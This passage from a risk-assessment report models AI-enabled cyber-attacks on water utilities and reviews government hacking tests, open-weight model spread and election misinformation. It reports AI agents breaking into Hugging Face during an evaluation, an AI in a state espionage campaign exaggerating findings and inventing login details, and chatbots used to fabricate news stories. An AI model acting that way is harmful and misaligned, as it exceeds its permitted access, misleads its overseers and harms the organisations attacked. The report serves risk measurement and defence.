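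For the water companies, a fault tree could supply the 2 per cent at the end of the event tree. A long outage happens if the attacker locks the pump controllers AND the staff cannot run the pumps by hand. They cannot do so if nobody on duty has the training OR the manual valves have seized. Let the chances of locked controllers, untrained staff and seized valves be 14, 10 and 5 per cent (also invented), and treat them as independent:

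*chance of no manual control = 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05) = 14.5 per cent*

*chance of a long outage = 0.14 × 0.145 = about 2 per cent*

The tree also shows the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. Here they are locked controllers with no trained staff on duty, and locked controllers with seized valves. A company that let AI run its pumps and laid off engineers could raise the chance of having no trained staff on duty to 60 per cent. The chance of a long outage would then rise to almost 9 per cent.

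These methods come from industries where a single accident can be a disaster. As Touzet and colleagues recount, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to combine fault trees and event trees systematically to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident. Interest in the methods grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with older methods. Probabilistic assessment was already spreading in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and civil aviation began moving towards it in the late 1990s.

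Engineers can analyse a reactor part by part because its pumps and valves have known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that they cannot break down a modern AI system in this way, and that it may fail in ways no one has diagrammed. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) likewise says that fault trees and event trees alone might be too simple for catastrophic AI risks. These objections are strongest when the failure happens inside the AI system. They are weaker when an outsider only uses AI as a tool to attack, for example, a water company, because engineers can still analyse the company's pumps and valves in the usual way.

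Misinformation is harder to fit into a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch one whose top event is an AI-enabled campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". People could argue for years over whether an election had been destabilised, whereas a reactor core is either damaged or not. An assessor would need a more specific top event, such as "the losing candidate refuses to leave office".

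A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree around one central event. For a water company, this might be "an intruder controls the pumps". The left side shows the causes, such as stolen passwords, and the barriers that might stop them. The right side shows the consequences, such as dry taps, and the barriers that might limit them, such as manual controls. The diagram fits on one page, often leaves out probabilities, and makes a missing barrier easy to spot. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties for their simplicity and their focus on safeguards. However, the diagram can make barriers look more independent than they are. If the same AI model screens logins and directs the emergency response, one flaw could remove a barrier on each side.

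### Bayesian networks and control loops

A Bayesian network can represent a shared flaw directly. Analysts draw each uncertain fact as a node, connect the nodes with arrows that show what influences what, and give each node a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives, a computer updates the probabilities throughout the network.

For the water companies, one node could be "the remote-access software has a serious flaw", with an invented probability of 10 per cent. If 32 per cent of attempts gain entry when the flaw exists and 2 per cent when it doesn't, the overall success rate is 5 per cent, as in the event tree. When one attempt succeeds, the probability of the flaw rises from 10 to 64 per cent. The chance that the next attempt on a neighbouring company succeeds then rises from 5 to 21 per cent, whereas an event tree with a fixed probability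 would keep it at 5 per cent.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose such networks for deciding when AI makes cyber risk intolerable. They favor the method because it can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and because analysts can also reason backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. They use phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving attackers access) to illustrate how to choose the variables.

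Some of the same researchers describe the drawbacks in a later report on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The probability tables can grow exponentially. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, and for AI most would be guesses. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

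System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, AI software that controls water pressure might receive a ten-minute-old reading, raise the pressure as it should for that reading, and burst a water main. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, what orders each controller can give and what feedback it receives. They use the diagram to list unsafe orders, such as "raise the pressure without a fresh reading", and the circumstances that could lead to each.

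STPA does not normally yield probabilities, so a minister cannot use it to decide which danger to deal with first. It also works best when analysts understand how the controller makes decisions, which they often don't if the controller is an AI model. Analysts can still list the dangerous commands the model might give and install a relief valve that makes the worst of them harmless.

### Published models of AI risk

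*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps one path from hazard to harm for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For cyber offence, the hazard is an AI model with hacking skills, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to infrastructure and supply chains.

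Chin drew on published research and on historical parallels such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The path for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin gives no probabilities or severities and acknowledges that each path is only one of many, so little can be checked against events. The maps help show where precautions could go, from limits on what a model can do to preparations that contain the damage. But Chin classifies the harm from cyber offence as mostly confined to those directly involved, which hardly fits an attack on a power grid, and misinformation is not among the six risks.

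Wisakanto and colleagues offer a procedure and a workbook for assessing a particular AI system. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths from these to harm and place each path in a band for likelihood and a band for severity. Touzet and colleagues summarise the suggested calculation:

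*chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance that the misuse causes harm*

Probability ranges suit the available evidence. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, their product could range from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The assessors supply the data themselves, from tests, technical documents and expert opinion, so the quality of the result depends on who does the assessment. They must write down their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible" in their workshop report, but Wisakanto co-wrote it. Jackson and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet check a model of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes.

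Researchers led by the organisation SaferAI have gone furthest in putting numbers on cyber-attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, two of which cover sabotage of critical infrastructure, at a small facility and a large one. Each model multiplies four factors:

*yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

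They estimate the chance of success step by step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), contrasts causal modeling, which follows the order of events, with a "safety case", in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough.

The team estimated the risk without AI from reports by police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and one specialist reviewed each model. To estimate what AI adds, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small companies. For the other eight models, including both on infrastructure, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five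 imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The model multiplies these factors, so the differences compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher. Both groups' estimates could also be far from the truth, since the comparison only tests them against each other.

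With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for these decreases. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages for a reason unrelated to real attacks.

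The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures but thinks the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Even comparisons need care if the way an AI system states its uncertainty can help turn an increase into a decrease. The models measure harm only in dollars, so a government could not use them to estimate how many people an attack on the water supply would kill. They also leave out any new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI.

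### What a doubtful model is good for

The workshop's experts worried that a tree may leave out branches nobody has thought of. The tree for the 20 water companies, for example, has no branch for an employee who sabotages the pumps. Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

A missing branch can also distort the choice between precautions. With AI, the tree predicts 0.08 outages a year. Suppose that better protection against entry would halve the share of attackers who get in, and that better manual controls would halve the share who cause a long outage once they reach the controls. Either precaution would cut the predicted total to 0.04. But if the tree omits attacks by employees, which would cause another 0.04 outages a year, the true total is 0.12. Better protection against entry would reduce that to 0.08, while better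 manual controls, which also work against employees, would reduce it to 0.06.

Another objection is that modellers often treat the steps as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If half of all attackers have such a system and succeed at each of two steps 20 per cent of the time, while the other half always fail, the average success rate is 10 per cent at each step. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at both, but the true figure is 2 per cent, and the error grows with every further step. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. Asking about every connection is impractical, though, because a model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related.

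Adding steps to a causal model can also create false precision, making a guess look better founded than it is. To avoid this, the US Navy keeps probabilistic estimates out of its safety certification for submarines, on the grounds that nobody can verify them.

Attackers also adapt. As Touzet and colleagues observe, criminals who have failed 100 times will design their next attempt differently, so a fixed success rate may be too low. If the water companies repair their remote-access software, gangs may break in through a supplier instead, and the repair will achieve less than the tree predicts. Analysts can add such reactions to a model, but each one requires more guesses. If they leave the reactions out, they have to revise the model often. The workshop's experts generally wanted models to be revised after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system.

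Defenders of causal models reply that a model can be wrong about the total and still show which estimate matters most. An analyst can find that estimate by varying each one across its plausible range. In the water example, the share of attempts that gain entry might be 4 to 6 per cent, while the share of control-system intrusions that cause a long outage might be 0.2 to 20 per cent. Better records of break-ins could therefore change the total by a factor of 1.5 at most, while better knowledge of how often intrusions cause long outages could change it by a factor of 100. The companies should start by studying that step, perhaps by having engineers try to restore the supply with the controllers locked.

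Jackson and colleagues add that several models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of precautions, which they count as a good sign. This agreement is a weaker sign if the modellers all relied on the same incident reports or used the same AI system to simulate their experts.

The reply is convincing when an assessor wants to direct research or compare precautions, provided that no branch missing from the model accounts for most of the risk. It does not help a regulator decide whether a risk is low enough to accept, because that decision depends on the total risk.

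Besides considering the total, nuclear and aviation regulators require designs to withstand specified failures, however unlikely. According to Touzet and colleagues, a reactor must, for example, survive a burst coolant pipe while a safety system is also out of action, and an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. It would be hard to give a similar guarantee for an AI model, because even its developers barely understand how it works, but a pumping station is easier to test. A regulator could require every water company to restore its supply by hand within 12 hours of losing its controllers. Inspectors could check this in a drill without knowing how many attackers there will be or what AI they will have.

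## How much AI adds to offensive cyber operations

The event tree for the 20 water companies assumed that AI doubles both the number of attempted intrusions and the share that gain entry. To replace those invented figures with real ones, an assessor has to estimate uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives an actor beyond what the actor could do with other available tools. For an extortion gang, these tools include search engines, hacking software sold on criminal markets, hired specialists and any AI model the gang could already download.

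Uplift is different from capability, which is what a model can do in a test, though people often confuse the two. A model that only the security teams of large companies can use gives criminals no uplift, however capable it is. Intent is a separate factor, since a gang with full access to the model has little reason to shut down a water supply if nobody will pay it to stop. The target's defences also matter, because a model that defeats an unguarded network may fail against one where staff are watching for intruders.

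### Why a test score does not give the uplift

Suppose that a new model solves 90 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. Assessors then measure how often different attackers break into the same moderately defended network. (All the figures are invented.)

| Attackers | Success with ordinary tools | Success with an older AI model that anyone can download | Success with the new model | Uplift from the new model |
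|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1% | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Criminal gangs | 20% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| State teams | 80% | 81% | 84% | 3 points |

The test score is the same for every group of attackers, but the uplift for gangs is five times that for beginners or state teams. The uplift also depends heavily on the baseline. Beginners are 12 times as likely to succeed with the new model as with ordinary tools, but the older model already provided most of that gain. An official deciding whether to restrict the new model needs the figures in the last column. A water company deciding what to spend on defence needs the total success rates, because its attackers will use whatever tools work.

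The number of attackers also matters. If AI raises the success rate of 10,000 beginners by three percentage points and each tries once, there will be 300 more break-ins. A rise of fifteen points for 100 gangs, also trying once each, would add only 15, though those 15 could do more damage.

### What government testers have found

The firmest public evidence on capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It runs competing models on the same tasks, usually several times each. Some tasks test a single skill, while others require a model to carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network, called a "cyber range".

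One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

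Mythos Preview failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. An assessment based on the first result would have been out of date within weeks, although no new model had been announced.

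The results also depend on how much computation the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released over 18 months, found that each doubling of computation added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a limit. A wealthy attacker might therefore get further than the testers did.

Much like METR, AISI tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, but it uses hacking tasks and requires 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends, but AISI can no longer measure by how much, because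 only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The models also began with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The lack of a penalty for alarms matters a great deal when an attacker can make repeated attempts. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt who could try ten times unnoticed would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). On a network with active defenders, the first failure might end the campaign.

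AISI has since built harder ranges. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest one, in which the designers had planted no flaw. This removes one reason to discount the earlier results, because a planted flaw guarantees there is something to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that all organisations need to reconsider their risk.

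These tests come close to measuring uplift for beginners. If a model can complete an attack by itself, a beginner who directs it can do nearly everything the model can, at least against weakly defended targets. The tests are much less informative about how much the same model would help an experienced state team.

### Mythos Preview and the outside review

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). The company did not put the model on general sale. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers said they were more concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws.

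Companies have a commercial interest in describing their products as exceptionally powerful, so outside scrutiny was useful. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The reviewers combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. However, several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners received.

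The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent models follow long-term trends and did not make a sudden jump. It cites a software-engineering test on which researchers' forecast of 87 per cent for early 2026 was nearly right. Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it is built from hacking tests. Even so, a seven-month lead over a fast trend means that attackers would have gained the same skills by about the end of the year anyway.

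The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, and a large increase in searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better than its predecessors. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

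The curl result comes closer to measuring uplift than the count of flaws does, because it compares the new model with tools its users already had. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview could still save defenders a lot of work by confirming and prioritising flaws, and attackers would save the same work.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI can also find flaws in the mathematics that software relies on. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The AI model Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding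 the attack, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Halving a key's strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each lost bit halves the work. A fall from 128 bits to 64 would cut it by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the discovery harmed no one. It is still strong evidence of capability, because the two years of expert review show roughly what people had managed without the model.

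In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" US standards.

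Britain had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid and said it affected algorithms in current use. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He also said it was separate from the research Anthropic had published that Monday, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards.

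Attackers may have gained nothing so far, because the companies have restricted access to the findings. But two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third will, so it matters how quickly systems move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but the NCSC's deadline for the most important British systems is still the end of 2030. Martin reports Whitehouse's estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic. Even so, a power station or water works could still be using old equipment, and outsiders cannot tell which systems are exposed until someone names the affected algorithms.

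### Attacks that have already used AI

Records of real attacks can show whether anyone with access to a model chooses to misuse it, which tests cannot. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps attackers, because nobody observes the same attackers working without it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes the best-known case. The company detected the campaign that September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers posed as legitimate security testers to get Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes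 invented login details that did not work.

If labour were the only limit, a group that hands 80 to 90 per cent of its work to AI could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. That is an upper estimate, since people would also have to check the AI's output for false claims. The group may have gained little skill, because state hackers were breaking into such organisations long before they had AI. The account comes from the company whose product the hackers used. The company had the best view of the activity but published few technical details that others could check.

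A criminal case suggests that AI adds more to an attacker's skill. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Extortion on that scale would usually take a team.

Attacks can also happen without a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

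### How long a restriction delays the spread

Restricting a model limits access to its capabilities only until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Downloadable models are called "open-weight" because their developers publish the trained parameters, and a developer cannot recall one after release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between the most capable models and the leading open-weight models at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

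Assessments of this gap can quickly become outdated, as the history of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI shows. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished once in ten attempts. On a test of 41 real browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

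Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview. So about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model of roughly the same ability, at least on those ranges.

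Moonshot had tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyber-attacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, while the original K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement since July by about a sixth. A rival open-weight model scored 85.7 per cent, so an attacker could use that one instead.

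Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models, $46 with one Chinese open-weight model and $1.19 with another, although the cheapest model was also less capable.

This evidence favours the British government's Open Frontier scenario, in which downloadable models are nearly as good as the best, over the one in which they lag by 18 months. A restriction that lasts about half a year is still useful if defenders use the time, but it is a poor reason to postpone repairs that take three years.

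### Whether AI makes a cyber catastrophe likelier

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, urges governments to treat these developments as a national security risk that needs urgent action. The argument for expecting a catastrophe goes further. Its premises are that AI is getting better at cyber-attacks, access to that ability spreads within months, defenders install fixes slowly, and one flaw in a popular product exposes everyone who uses it. The conclusion is that many attackers will eventually be able to hit a very large number of targets before the owners have fixed them, and that the combined damage could be catastrophic.

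There is strong evidence that AI is getting better at offensive cyber operations. Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, which is a fair reason for doubt, but a weaker one now that AISI has added defences and removed planted flaws. That doubt still applies to organisations with good security teams, which many banks have but few small water companies do.

The main objection about access is that defenders get the tools first. Project Glasswing gave software makers months to repair flaws before a comparable model became public, and those repairs are permanent. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws and its makers use the head start to repair 800. Attackers later find 100 of the original 1,000 at random. Customers who have installed the repairs are exposed to about 20 of these, and everyone else to all 100. If half the customers have installed them, the average exposure is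 60, so slow installation has halved the benefit.

The speed of repair is therefore central to the argument. The telecoms company Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers have become faster. The security company Mandiant calculated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, before AI could do much of this work.

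An invented rate of repair shows why those days matter. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, then

*share still exposed after 63 days = 0.5^(63/30) = 23 per cent*

*share still exposed after 5 days = 0.5^(5/30) = 89 per cent*

AI can also help defenders by writing and testing security patches. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet. Automatic updates can patch a laptop that quickly, but the owner of a treatment works may have to stop the machinery first, and some old equipment no longer gets patches at all.

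The 2017 NotPetya attack is the standard example of how one weakness can expose many targets. Russian military hackers corrupted an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the malware spread to companies around the world. It also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

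Even that loss was far below most thresholds for a catastrophe, which is the best historical objection to the argument. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has worked with Cambridge researchers on scenarios with much larger losses. In one from 2015, hackers black out the north-eastern United States, and in one from 2023, they disrupt a major financial payments system.

| Event or scenario | Estimated economic loss | Compared with Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion threshold | Compared with the $10 trillion yardstick in RAND's assessment |
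|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | About a tenth | About a thousandth |
| Lloyd's power-grid scenario | $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its worst version | 2.4 to 10 times | A fortieth to a tenth |
| Lloyd's payments scenario | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion | 22 to 160 times | About a fifth to 1.6 times |

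The scenarios do not show that such losses are likely. But the historical record is less reassuring about future attacks than about past ones, because most of it comes from a time when few attackers had the skills that a downloadable model now provides. The record still suggests that damage to computers is often reversible, unlike damage from a nuclear weapon. Greenberg describes how the shipping company Maersk rebuilt a network of 45,000 computers within weeks. Maersk was also lucky, because it could recover a vital set of records only from one machine in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

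Physical harm is harder to cause than data loss. Hackers who attacked Ukraine's electricity companies in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers, but staff restored the supply by hand within hours. To do lasting damage, an attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of a particular plant and has to overcome safety devices that don't depend on its computers. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower suggests that AI is reducing the first difficulty, although Cooling Tower is a simulation and still very different from a working plant. Manual controls, such as valves turned by hand, work just as well against an attacker with AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though these may or may not do serious damage.

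Supporters of the argument tend to leave out intent. Criminals usually want their victims to survive and pay, and governments fear retaliation. AI gives neither a new reason to cause a catastrophe, but it may give the necessary skills to small groups that never had such restraint.

The argument gives good reason to expect large, expensive attacks to become more common, and an event several times the size of NotPetya would not be surprising. The case for a loss of $10 trillion is much weaker. Attackers would have to keep essential services down for a long time in many places at once, and whether they could do that depends on how failures spread between sectors and how well people can work without their computers.

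### What an assessor should measure

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign people of similar skill to two groups and ask both to attack a realistic, defended test network. One group has ordinary tools and the best AI model anyone can download, and the other also has the new model. The difference in success between the groups is the new model's uplift for people at that skill level. Murray and colleagues could use such results in their risk models instead of answers from simulated experts.

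These trials need more people than a test of the model alone. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. For a rise from 20 to 45 per cent, about 50 in each group would be enough. Skilled hackers are expensive, and Kimi K3's much more capable successor came out only three months after it, so a large trial could be obsolete before publication. A sensible compromise would be to run cheap automated tests on every important model and hold a human trial once a year to check how well the automated scores predict uplift.

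Assessors should also record how long each sector takes to repair a flaw after its disclosure. The share of systems still exposed when the first attack arrives is more useful than the median repair time. If half of all water companies repair a flaw within a week and a tenth never do, the median is no more than a week, but attackers still have plenty of targets.

Incident rates are the hardest of these measures to interpret. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, compared with 89 the year before, but those totals do not separate out the incidents that involved AI, and victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used it. AI developers can detect misuse of models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did in 2025, but not of models that attackers download and run privately. As downloadable models improve, the number of cases that developers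 report could fall while misuse rises. Assessors therefore need data on victims, including how many organisations of each type suffered an attempt, how many attempts succeeded, and how long each service was down.

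## Whether false information can amount to a catastrophe

A false message does no damage until somebody acts on it, whereas a cyber-attack does damage as soon as the attacker's code runs. An assessor of false information therefore has to explain what people will do as well as what the technology can do.

Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* defines misinformation as incorrect information that people share without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is information spread by someone who knows it is false. Synthetic media are text, images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic picture or recording of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Automated persuasion is the use of AI to change what people think or do, often through conversation.

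The terms only partly overlap. A chatbot that tells a voter the wrong deadline spreads misinformation, even though nobody has lied. An AI model that changes someone's mind with accurate statistics engages in automated persuasion without false information.

### The steps from a fake to a disaster

To show that false information could cause a catastrophe, an assessor has to establish five links.

| Link | What the assessor has to show | What people often offer instead |
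|---|---|---|
| Production | AI makes the content cheaper, better or more plentiful than it would otherwise be | A count of fakes |
| Exposure | The people who matter for the outcome see it | Total views, or money spent |
| Belief | They believe something they would not otherwise have believed | Proof that people cannot spot fakes |
| Behaviour | They act differently | A shift on an attitude scale |
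| Damage | An institution fails, or people die, because of what they did | Proof that many people acted |

There is less evidence for the lower rows of the table. Researchers can count fakes and run experiments on belief, but they can hardly ever observe the same election or evacuation both with and without the false message.

### Fakes in the elections of 2024 and 2026

The best-known deepfake of the 2024 American campaign was a January phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

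*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also doubt forecasts of extinction by AI, estimated what each would have cost to make without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the rest could have been reproduced cheaply without AI, so the uplift, as the term is used for cyber-attacks, was small. However, the sample contains only uses that somebody noticed, so it would probably miss a successful covert operation.

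By the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns were using AI openly and on a much larger scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending rose more than 3,000-fold from the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90 per cent of the adverts. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI.

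*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which by mid-October had found 220 adverts that AI had at least partly generated. Advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them, or more than $600,000 per advert, whereas the magician's audio cost a dollar. Campaigns still have to pay for people's attention, even though AI has made the content nearly free.

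The spending doesn't seem to have won many votes. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence about the adverts' effect, since the Republicans might have lost by more without them. A campaign could measure their effect by showing the adverts in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results with those in other districts.

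Foreign governments have less to fear from fines and prosecutors than American consultants do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Real editors published the stories, but that doesn't show that many people read them or changed their minds.

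### Wrong answers that nobody intended

Chatbots can also mislead voters by mistake. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers asked each service common election questions taken from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

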